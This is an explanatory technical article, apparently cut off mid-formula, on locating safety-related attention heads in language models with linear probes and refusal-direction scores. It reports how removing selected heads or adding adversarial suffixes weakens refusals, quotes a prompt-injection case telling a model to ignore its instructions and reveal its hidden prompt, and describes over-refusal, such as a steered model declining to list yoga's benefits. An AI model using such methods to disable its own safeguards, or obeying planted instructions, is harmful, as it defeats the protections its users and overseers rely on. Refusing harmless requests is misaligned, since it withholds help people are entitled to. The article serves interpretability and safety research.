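# Finding safety-critical attention heads in language models with linear probes and attention metrics

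## Attention heads, refusal, and what makes a head critical

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly every current model is a transformer, a stack of layers that each contain an attention module and a feed-forward network. The attention module is made up of attention heads, which work in parallel, each gathering information from earlier tokens and writing a result back at the current one. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, have tried to find out which heads these refusals depend on. If there are only a few, a developer could monitor them with little computation. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safeguard that depends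 on so few components may also be easy to bypass.

Much of this work starts with either a linear probe or an attention metric. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "harmful request", from a head's output. An attention metric measures which tokens a head attends to. Either can be used to rank heads, but whether the top-ranked heads are "safety-critical" depends on how they work and on which of several meanings of "critical" is used.

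### How one head works

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of heads. At each token position, the model keeps a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and every head and feed-forward layer adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because a head in an early layer can add a vector that a head in a much later layer uses.

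Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$ when it reaches the head. Three matrices of learned weights turn it into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It takes the dot product, divides by the square root of the head's dimension $d_{\text{head}}$, and applies a softmax, which makes the results positive and scales them to sum to 1:

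$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The head uses them to average the value vectors, and a fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

The vector $r_i$ is the head output before the output projection, and $h_i$ is the head output after it. The model adds $h_i$ from every head in the layer to $x_i$, and the feed-forward network then adds its own contribution. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, and the way the model encodes token positions.)

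This example uses an invented head small enough to work through by hand. The prompt is "steal a car", the residual stream holds two numbers per token, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is 1, so each query, key and value is a single number. The residual vectors are (1, 0) for "steal", (0, 1) for "a" and (0.5, 1) for "car". Suppose the first number tracks how closely a word is associated with theft. The key equals the first number, the value is four times the first number, and the query is twice the second number.

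At "car" the query is 2, and the keys for the three tokens are 1, 0 and 0.5. The scores are 2, 0 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The values are 4, 0 and 2, so the head output before projection is 0.665 × 4 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.245 × 2 = 3.15. If the output projection adds this number to the second slot, the residual vector at "car" changes from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 4.15), and that position now carries information mostly from "steal". If "steal" is replaced with "wash", whose vector is (0, 0), the same arithmetic gives an output of 1.15.

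$W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it moves and where in the residual stream it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are completely separable. If $W_V$ were zero in the example, "steal" would still receive 0.665 of the attention, but the head would write nothing.

Papers differ over which vector they call the head's output. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses separate symbols for the vectors before and after projection, which avoids confusion. In Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the vector before projection, $r_i$, has 128 numbers, and the vector after it, $h_i$, has 4,096. For a linear probe the choice matters little in principle, because any linear function of $h_i$ is also a linear function of $r_i$. It matters much more when comparing a head's output with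 a direction in the residual stream, because only $h_i$ is in that space.

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B has 28 layers of 28, or 784. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists grouped-query attention, a newer design used in Llama 3, among the common variants. In this design, several heads share one set of keys and values, but each head still has its own queries and so its own attention pattern, and researchers still count it as a head.

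Each head produces an output at every token position, so a prompt of 50 tokens yields 50 outputs per head. Most studies keep only the output at the last prompt token. The output at a position can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in "steal a car" the output at "steal" cannot depend on what the user wants to steal. The output at the last token can depend on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first token of its reply from the residual stream at that position.

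The "last token" of a prompt can mean either the last token of the user's instruction or the last token of the full chat template, which usually adds a few special tokens after the instruction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the residual stream at these two positions. Both can carry information about the entire request. But in the three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models studied, the vectors at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. A study that measures only the final token may therefore capture whether the model will refuse more than whether it represents the request as harmful.

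### Recognising harm, refusing, and resisting planted instructions

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, often with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". A model recognises harm when its internal state differs between harmful and harmless requests, whatever it then replies. It may answer a harmful request that it internally distinguishes from harmless ones. It may also refuse a harmless request because of its wording, which researchers call over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill the lights in a room.

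To measure refusal, many studies search the reply for phrases from a fixed list. To measure harm, they more often ask a separate judge model whether the reply contains harmful content. The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. For $N$ requests with replies $R_1, \dots, R_N$,

$$\text{harmful-response rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(R_n)$$

where $D$ equals 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, use the more common name, attack success rate, though the formula applies equally when nobody has disguised the request. Refusal rate and harmful-response rate need not add up to 100%, because an incoherent reply neither refuses nor helps.

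Prompt injection raises a different problem, because the danger depends on an instruction's source as much as its content. In direct injection, a hostile user types the instruction. Indirect injection involves three parties, which *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes as a user with a legitimate task, an agent that acts for the user, and an external source that the agent consults. The attacker plants an instruction in that source. In one test case from Gupta and Tembey's *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), the user wants a summary of a support ticket, which contains a note instructing the model to ignore its system instructions and reveal its hidden prompt.

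A model that resists this attack writes the summary without refusing anything, so a head that matters for refusal may be irrelevant here. Gupta and Tembey also distinguish the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, since the note is there whether or not the model follows it.

The weakness arises because trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model as one token sequence, and the same layers process both. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, warns that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. The formulas for a head contain no term for who wrote a token, so a head can treat the developer's instruction and the planted one differently only if their positions, or something in the residual stream, distinguish them.

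### Four claims inside one word

To call a head critical to refusal is to make at least one of four claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest is that the label is readable, meaning that someone who sees only the head's output can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The invented head passes this test on its two prompts. It gives 3.15 for "steal a car" and 1.15 for "wash a car", so a cut-off at 2 separates them.

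A stronger claim is that the head writes toward refusal, meaning its projected output pushes the residual stream in a direction associated with refusing. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each head adds along any chosen direction. However, that contribution may not last, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete what earlier ones have written.

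A head is necessary for a behaviour if removing it changes the behaviour. Zhou and colleagues use this criterion to define safety parameters as the parts of a model whose removal most reduces the probability that the model rejects harmful requests. A head is sufficient if changing it alone produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the usual test for sufficiency, which copies a component's activation from a run that contains the relevant information into a run that lacks it and checks whether the behaviour appears.

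The invented head shows how freely these claims vary. Its output is the same in every row below, and only the rest of the model changes. In rows with a second head, that head adds 5 for "steal a car" and nothing for "wash a car".

| Rest of the model | Label readable? | Writes toward refusal? | Necessary to refuse "steal a car"? | Sufficient to make the model refuse "wash a car"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
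| Refuses when the second number exceeds 3; no other head contributes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses above 3; a second head adds to the same number | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refuses above 7; a second head adds to the same number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignores the second number; refuses on the first, where the second head writes | Yes | No | No | No |

With two heads and a threshold of 3, the second number for "steal a car" reaches 1 + 3.15 + 5 = 9.15. Removing the original head lowers it to 6, which is still above the threshold, so the model continues to refuse. With a threshold of 7, the same removal ends the refusal. A probe on the original head would show perfect separation in every case, because the head itself doesn't change.

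Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found the same gap in very small trained networks, with two layers and one head per layer. The networks learned to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could partly recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions it found did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. Further tests indicated that depth information helped to compute where the head attends, although the network could do without the part that the probe had located.

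*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) found similar evidence in a full-sized language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It compared the internal features that a truthfulness probe weighted most with those that drove the model's answers, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Conversely, a component with a low probe score can still affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some middle-layer tokens influenced the count although a probe could barely read the count from them.

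This looseness is common in the field. In a pilot study for *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. They blame unsettled terminology more than bad experiments. They are also stricter than Barez and colleagues about necessity. They argue that an average change after removal shows that the intervention affects the tested prompts, but that necessity concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt with everything else held fixed. A researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without a head, but removing the head still means putting something in its place, if only zeros, and the result can depend on that choice.

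A probe on a head's output directly tests only whether information can be read from that output. Even showing that the head writes toward refusal requires comparing its projected output with some axis for refusal, such as the refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean residual-stream vectors for harmful and harmless prompts.

An attention metric measures where the head attends, which is not on the list of four. It can support a version of readability if the attention pattern differs reliably between two kinds of prompt, as it does in the invented example, where the first word receives 0.665 of the attention when it is "steal" and 0.212 when it is "wash". The metric doesn't show what the head moves from those tokens, or whether it moves anything. Linear probes and attention metrics both observe the model without altering it, so a head that ranks highly on either is a candidate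 head until someone changes it and checks what the model does.

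## Training a linear probe on each head

One way to find candidate heads is to train a separate linear probe on each head's output and rank the heads by how well their probes predict the label. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) used this method to look for heads related to truthfulness. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) applied almost the same procedure to harmful requests.

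### From labelled prompts to a ranking

Wei and colleagues started with 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public set of such prompts, and 420 harmless ones from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. One of their two models, Llama-2-7B-chat, has 1,024 attention heads, each with its own probe. A single pass over a prompt produces every head's output, so 840 passes supply the data for all the probes.

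Li and colleagues take each head's 128-number output at the last token, before the output projection. This step is easy to get wrong in code. Researchers usually record activations with a hook, a small function attached to one of the model's modules. A hook on the output of the whole attention module returns the vector after the output projection, when the model has already added the heads together. Splitting that vector into 32 equal pieces gives 32 mixtures of all the heads.

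*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) measured how much this error changed the results of a removal experiment on a simple copying task. The per-head effects from the faulty hook correlated at only 0.057 with those from a correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. A probe trained on one of those pieces would have the same fault, because its score would not describe any single head.

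For one head, write $r_n$ for its output on prompt $n$ and set the label $y_n$ to 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The probe has a weight vector $\theta$ of the same length as $r_n$ and a bias $b$, and it estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful:

$$p_n = \sigma(\theta \cdot r_n + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

(Li and colleagues leave out the bias in their formula.) Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ training prompts, usually with a penalty on large weights:

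$$L(\theta, b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[y_n \log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\Big] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, stops the weights from growing without limit when a boundary separates the two classes perfectly. The invented head from earlier outputs 3.15 for "steal a car" and 1.15 for "wash a car". With $\theta = 2$ and $b = -4.3$, the probe gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the cross-entropy is 0.127. Doubling both parameters moves the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02 and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.018. Each further doubling lowers it again, so without the penalty no finite weights would minimize it.

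The researcher then measures each probe's accuracy on prompts not used in training, treating a probability above 0.5 as "harmful", and ranks the heads by this accuracy. The top $k$ become the candidate heads. The researcher has to choose $k$. Li and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that worked best for changing the model's answers.

### Why training accuracy means nothing here

Suppose a researcher has 100 training prompts and each head outputs 128 numbers. A probe classifies all 100 prompts correctly if $\theta \cdot r_n + b$ equals 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. These conditions form 100 linear equations in 129 unknowns (128 weights and the bias), which have a solution for any choice of labels unless the outputs are affinely dependent. Even if the researcher assigned the labels at random, a perfect probe would still exist for nearly every head,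 so training accuracy doesn't show whether a head carries information about harm.

Adding training examples gradually reduces the probe's ability to fit random labels. If the labels are assigned by coin toss and the head's outputs vary in all 128 directions, there is still a 50% chance that some probe fits 258 examples perfectly, which is twice the probe's 129 parameters. Wei and colleagues split their 840 prompts 5 to 2, leaving 600 for training. A perfect fit to random labels is practically impossible with 600 examples, but training accuracy would still overstate the probe's accuracy on new prompts.

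The other 240 prompts form the validation set. If a probe's true accuracy is 95%, its measured accuracy on this set will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. Choosing the best of 1,024 heads also favours those that happened to do well on these prompts. These errors matter little when probes on a few heads are far more accurate than the rest, as Li and colleagues found for truthfulness.

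### Truthfulness, where some heads stood out

Li and colleagues trained probes on the heads of LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. They paired each answer with its question to get 5,918 examples and used four fifths of them for training. On the rest, the best head's probe reached 83.3% accuracy, while the probes for many heads in each layer did no better than chance. A probe trained on the combined outputs of all heads reached 84.4%, so the best head's 128 numbers held nearly as much linearly readable information about whether an answer was true as the outputs of all the heads combined.

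To steer the model, Li and colleagues added a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head at every generated token, pushing the output towards the side associated with true answers. This raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The ranking of heads had some practical value beyond prediction, since intervening on the selected heads in LLaMA-7B gave a score of 42.3%, against 35.4% for intervening on every head.

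The same experiments also show that the direction that best separates true from false answers in a probe can be a poor one for changing what the model writes. Li and colleagues compared several directions in which to push the selected heads. The probe's own weight vector raised LLaMA-7B's combined score only from 30.5% to 34.8%, barely ahead of a random direction at 31.2%. The 42.3% came from pushing along the line from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. They also report a gap of about 40 percentage points between the probes' accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, so much of the information the probes could read evidently never reached the output.

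### Harmful requests, where nearly every head does well

When Wei and colleagues applied the method to harmful instructions, no head scored near the chance level of 0.5. In Llama-2-7B-chat, probes on about half of the 1,024 heads exceeded 0.95 accuracy, and the lowest accuracy was 0.78. In the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 1,600 heads, the lowest was 0.74. Middle layers scored higher than those at either end of the network.

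The difference between the two studies is probably largely due to the prompts. True and false answers in TruthfulQA follow the same questions, but AdvBench and Alpaca instructions differ in topic and vocabulary as well as harmfulness. A probe could therefore be accurate even on a head that only passes on information about the words, a kind of shortcut that affects all probing.

A ranking with so many high scores is hard to use. On 240 validation prompts, an accuracy above 0.95 means at least 229 correct, which leaves only 12 possible scores for roughly 512 heads, an average of more than 40 heads per score. A list of the top ten would depend heavily on how the code breaks ties and on which prompts fell into the validation set. Wei and colleagues concluded that judging safety is "relatively straightforward" for individual heads, and that locating the parts critical to safety requires a finer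 unit than the head.

They also removed varying numbers of the heads that probes ranked highest from Llama-2-7B-chat and compared the results with those of their own method, which removes individual weights. Their method uses gradients to estimate how much each weight matters to refusals and to ordinary tasks, then selects weights that rank high for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. At equal levels of general ability, removing those weights consistently produced a higher harmful-response rate than removing the top-ranked heads. The 13-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

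This result is evidence against using probe accuracy to measure a head's importance to refusal, as Wei and colleagues conclude. But their method could pick weights anywhere in the network, including the feed-forward layers, whereas probing could pick only whole heads. A head may have several functions, and removing it disrupts them all. Some of the gap may therefore come from the size and location of the removed parts rather than from the ranking. Comparing the heads picked by probing with an equal number of other heads would test the ranking more directly.

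### Cutting the training data to two examples

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the same saturation and proposed a way to avoid it. They studied the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT4-llama2-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, in which an image encoder turns the picture into vectors that a language model processes along with the text. They probed only the language model's heads, at the last input position.

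The harmful examples came from MM-SafetyBench, which hides harmful requests in pictures. The image names a crime, while the written question is usually innocuous, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown in the image. The benchmark contains no harmless examples, so Zheng and colleagues took them from another research group, which had used GPT-4 to write safe questions and paired them with generated images. The safe and unsafe prompts therefore came from different sources, although they were produced in similar ways.

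With 10% of the data for training and the rest for validation, probes on over half of the heads exceeded 80% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues then reduced the training share in stages to 0.1%, which came to two examples. The number of heads above 80% fell quickly, but a small group stayed above it. The researchers repeated the two-example test 20 times with different random examples, and they called the heads that kept a high average accuracy with little variation "safety heads".

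The head-selection procedure starts with one harmful and one harmless example, trains a probe on every head, and averages each head's validation accuracy over 20 draws of examples. If the average for the top $k$ heads passes a set threshold, the procedure stops. Otherwise it adds examples and tries again. One or two of each kind were usually enough. This reduces only the number of training examples, because the ranking still needs a labelled validation set.

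### What the two-example filter favours

Zheng and colleagues argue that scarce data forces a probe to rely on the most discriminative features. With only one harmful example, whose output is $r_1$, and one harmless example, whose output is $r_0$, minimising the loss makes $\theta$ point from $r_0$ towards $r_1$ and puts the boundary halfway between them, assuming the probe has a bias term with no penalty on it. The probe then labels each new prompt according to which of these two outputs is closer to the new prompt's output.

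The distance between two outputs depends on everything that varies in them, including features unrelated to harm. Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the second ranges from 0 to 10 depending on prompt length. The harmful training example gives (1, 9), the harmless one gives (0, 2), and a new harmful prompt gives (1, 3). The new prompt is 6 away from the harmful example but only about 1.4 from the harmless one, so the probe misclassifies it as harmless. With a few hundred training examples, the probe would learn to ignore length and make no mistakes. If the head's second number were almost constant, two examples would be enough for the probe to classify nearly every prompt correctly.

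A rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the average outputs for the two classes lie $D$ standard deviations apart, and the outputs scatter around those averages equally in $d$ directions, following a normal distribution. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{accuracy with ample data} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy with two examples} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{2D^2 + 3d}}\right)$$

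When $D = 4$, a probe trained on ample data reaches 98% accuracy for any $d$. With only two training examples, accuracy is about 86% for a head whose output scatters in 8 directions and 65% for one whose output scatters in 128. An 80% threshold would then keep the first head and drop the second, even though both encode the label equally well.

The filter thus favours heads in which the harmful–harmless difference dominates the variation in the output. Such heads suit a detector that must work with little training data, but the model does not necessarily use them. Later layers apply fixed weights, learned from an enormous amount of data, which can respond to a small component of a head's output however much the rest varies. A model could therefore base its refusals on the head whose second number tracks length and not use the cleaner one.

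### Head counts and the removal test

Zheng and colleagues offer evidence that their selected heads matter to the model's replies, partly by comparing three versions of LLaVA. The model had more safety heads and a 24% higher refusal rate when it received harmful requests as text alone than when images came with them. Further training on safety examples increased the number of safety heads and raised the refusal rate from 41.92% to 81.28%. The researchers infer that adding vision to a language model breaks some of its "shields" and that safety training restores them.

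Three versions are a small sample for a claim about what makes models vulnerable. The text-only condition also changed the input, so a head that hasn't itself changed might fail the 80% test on image prompts because harm is harder to detect in an image. If safety training makes harmful and harmless prompts more distinct throughout the network, it will increase both the number of accurate probes and the number of refusals, whether or not those heads produce the refusals.

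The removal test provides more direct evidence. Zheng and colleagues suppressed the selected heads and, for comparison, an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Removing random heads badly damaged the model, which began to produce irrelevant replies. Removing heads chosen with 10% of the data lowered the refusal rate and did less damage to general ability. Removing heads chosen with two examples lowered the refusal rate by 15% and left scores on MM-Vet, a general benchmark for vision-language models, almost unchanged.

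The preprint contradicts itself about the direction of these changes. It describes a drop in refusals, then says the refusal rate "steadily increases" as more safety heads are removed. The abstract and a second experiment both support the view that removal makes refusals rarer. That experiment used images slightly altered to make the model comply. With all heads in place, the harmful-response rate was 65.1%. Removing progressively larger sets of selected heads changed it to 70.8%, 69.9% and 93.4%.

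Most of that increase came only with the largest set. The paper describes the loss of general ability from removing a set that large as severe in one passage and slight in another. The severity matters because the study counts a reply as harmful if it contains none of the phrases on a list, so an incoherent reply can count as harmful. The list is also broad and includes "It's important to note", which often appears in replies that go on to help.

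With those cautions, the comparison with random heads is useful evidence and fills part of the gap left by Wei and colleagues. Removing the two-example heads had some effect on refusals and little on other abilities. The small effect on other abilities may follow from the filter itself, because other tasks are unlikely to depend on a head whose output varies with harmfulness and little else. How much refusal depends on the head is a separate question. The 15% drop shows that the selected heads contribute to refusal as a group, but not that the model relies mainly on them.

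### Using the selected heads as a detector

Zheng and colleagues also built a detector from the selected heads. It joins their outputs into one vector and applies a logistic regression before the model writes its first word. If the detector flags the prompt, the system adds a warning that instructs the model to refuse. Otherwise, it adds a note that the input is safe. The table shows the results on MM-SafetyBench and on VLGuard, a dataset in which the harmful content may be in the image or the text.

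| Model and benchmark | Harmful-response rate: original → with detector | Harmless requests answered: original → with detector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-SafetyBench | 87.21% → 3.57% | 94.94% → 90.03% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 83.87% → 2.55% | 97.85% → 98.92% |
| MiniGPT4-llama2-7B, MM-SafetyBench | 77.74% → 4.77% | 93.39% → 91.62% |
| MiniGPT4-llama2-7B, VLGuard | 46.42% → 1.72% | 99.11% → 99.28% |
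| Qwen-VL-Chat, MM-SafetyBench | 91.85% → 3.46% | 97.14% → 96.49% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, VLGuard | 56.81% → 1.24% | 97.85% → 97.75% |

These results are strong for such a simple classifier, but they are little evidence that the chosen heads are special. On MM-SafetyBench, Zheng and colleagues reached 94.04% accuracy using activations from LLaVA's image encoder alone, compared with 95.38% for the language model's heads. The image encoder doesn't process the question or help compose a refusal, so the images alone are enough to separate the classes on this benchmark. On VLGuard, the image encoder scored exactly 50%, while the language model's heads still reached 98.42%. VLGuard pairs each harmless training image with both a safe and an unsafe question, so the image alone is a poor guide to the class.

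Transfer to another dataset is a better test of the selection. The detector trained on MM-SafetyBench classified 88.6% of VLGuard correctly without further training, about ten points below a detector trained on VLGuard. Detectors built from randomly chosen heads transferred much worse. Adding more heads kept improving accuracy on MM-SafetyBench, but accuracy on VLGuard peaked at roughly 16 to 40 heads and then declined, presumably because the extra heads carried information specific to MM-SafetyBench. The few-shot filter therefore seems to find heads whose signal generalises better, which is useful for detection even if the model doesn't use that signal.

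Accuracy also depended on which tokens the head outputs came from. Outputs taken just before the reply began gave 95.38% on MM-SafetyBench and 98.42% on VLGuard. Averaging outputs over all the input tokens lowered these to 67.11% and 90.35%, and taking them at the last token of the finished reply lowered them to 89.55% and 92.12%.

Later studies also select a small number of heads. *AISA* (2026) trains a linear classifier on each head of text-only models and builds its detector from the top-ranked ones. Head outputs gave a better safety signal than the other activations it tested, and most of the selected heads were in the middle layers, as in Llama-2. *One Head to Rule Them All* uses a single head in a vision-language model and measures the angle by which hidden states deflect instead of training a probe. Its code release, *Oh Defense*, describes detection as near-perfect. The harmful examples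 in the release come from VLSafe, where the text states the harmful intent openly, and the safe ones come from LLaVA-Instruct-80K, a general instruction dataset. As with AdvBench and Alpaca, the two classes differ in much more than harm, so a single head may be enough to tell them apart.

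## Scoring heads against a single refusal direction

Training a separate probe for each head gives each head its own definition of "harmful", and two probes can reach the same accuracy using unrelated features. An alternative is to find a single direction in the residual stream associated with refusal and measure how much each head writes along it.

### Finding the direction

The usual recipe comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the residual-stream vectors for each group. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, the candidate direction is the difference between the two averages, the same kind of difference that Li and colleagues used to steer truthfulness:

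$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Each combination of a layer and a template token after the instruction gives one candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues used another 32 prompts of each kind to look for a candidate that stopped refusals when erased from the residual stream, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model little. They found one in each of 13 chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

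This is causal evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show which heads write it. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Dividing the direction among the heads

The residual-stream vector $x$ at the chosen layer and position is the token's embedding $e$ plus the outputs of all earlier components. Write $h_c$ for the output of head $c$ after the output projection, $m_l$ for the output of the feed-forward network in layer $l$, and $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Then, leaving out any constant bias terms,

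$$x = e + \sum_c h_c + \sum_l m_l \quad\Rightarrow\quad x\cdot\hat r = e\cdot\hat r + \sum_c h_c\cdot\hat r + \sum_l m_l\cdot\hat r$$

The head's direct contribution is $h_c \cdot \hat r$, which is positive if the head writes towards refusal and negative if it writes against it. The contributions add up exactly to the total. This sum excludes heads in later layers, although they can also write along $\hat r$.

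The refusal direction itself divides in the same way. If $\Delta h_c$ is the head's average output on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, and $\Delta m_l$ is the same for a feed-forward network, then

$$\lVert r\rVert = \sum_c \Delta h_c\cdot\hat r + \sum_l \Delta m_l\cdot\hat r$$

The embedding drops out because the template tokens are the same in every prompt.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards et al., 2026) applied this signed difference to whole attention modules and feed-forward networks in four models with about 2 to 24 billion parameters. Attention modules made the largest individual contributions in all four. A selected subset of 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer was enough to reproduce most of the direction's effect on refusals. That subset accounted for only 50% to 63% of the direction, and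 the rest came from many small contributions.

Arditi and colleagues had already used projections to pick out heads. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, they took the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions and added an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to make the model comply. The heads' contributions fell sharply, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix. They tested one small model and one suffix.

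### The same heads across 50 prompts

Huang and colleagues turned the projection into a ranking of heads. For prompt $p$, the score of head $c$ is

$$s_c^{(p)} = \frac{|h_c^{(p)}\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

where $h_c^{(p)}$ is the head's output at the last token. They computed it for 50 harmful AdvBench prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, ranking the heads separately for each prompt.

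In Llama-2, several heads were in the top 50 for every prompt. If each list were a random draw from the model's 1,024 heads, a given head would appear in only two or three of the 50 lists. The other models showed similar concentration. However, the selected heads were mostly at a different depth from those Zhou and colleagues found by removing heads, so the two methods mostly identify different heads as important.

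When Huang and colleagues removed each prompt's highest-scoring heads, the harmful-response rate rose substantially. Heavier removal damaged the replies themselves. The share of Qwen-7B-Chat's replies saying it was not sure what the user meant rose from zero before removal to 46% at the heaviest setting. The researchers interpret these replies as confusion, not as a recovery of safety. Beyond that setting, outputs became very short or incoherent. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with removing an equal number of random heads, so it is hard to tell how much of the change at any setting comes from the ranking.

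### A high score for a head that opposes refusal

The score takes an absolute value, so it discards the sign of each head's contribution. Suppose three heads, A, B and C, contribute +2.0, −1.8 and +0.3 on a harmful prompt, and nothing else contributes. The total is +0.5, so a model that refuses above 0.4 refuses this prompt.

Ranking by absolute value puts A first, B second and C third, although B opposes refusal. Removing A lowers the total to −1.5 and ends the refusal. Removing B raises it to +2.3. Removing both, as a test of the top two heads would, leaves +0.3, so removing B cancels most of the effect of removing A. Removing only C, the lowest-ranked head, leaves +0.2, which also ends the refusal.

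Huang and colleagues' score also uses only harmful prompts, so a head that writes the same amount along the direction on every prompt will rank high without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The table also includes invented contributions from the three heads on harmless prompts.

| Head | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference | Rank by absolute score on harmful prompts |
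|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | +1.9 | +0.1 | 1 |
| B | −1.8 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 2 |
| C | +0.3 | −0.7 | +1.0 | 3 |
| Total | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | |

C accounts for the whole difference between harmful and harmless prompts, because A and B cancel out. Yet A and B would rank highest on all 50 harmful prompts, and on harmless ones too. Finding the same heads across harmful prompts therefore shows that the ranking is stable, but not that the heads respond to harm. This may be less of a problem with real heads, since Siu and colleagues found that attention modules tended to write against the refusal direction, or at right angles to it, on harmless prompts. A study can avoid both problems by using the signed difference.

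### Training with half the heads switched off

Jailbreak prompts disguise or surround a harmful request so that the model answers it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, these prompts produced lower combined scores in the top eight heads than the original requests did. The researchers proposed a form of fine-tuning called attention head-level dropout to spread the safeguard across more heads.

During training on harmful instructions, the method multiplies each head's output by 0 or by 2, with equal probability. The doubling keeps the average size of the output unchanged. The model has to produce its refusal with a different random half of its heads each time, so it cannot rely on any particular few. With $\pi_{\theta,\beta}$ for the model with weights $\theta$ and dropout rate $\beta$, training minimises

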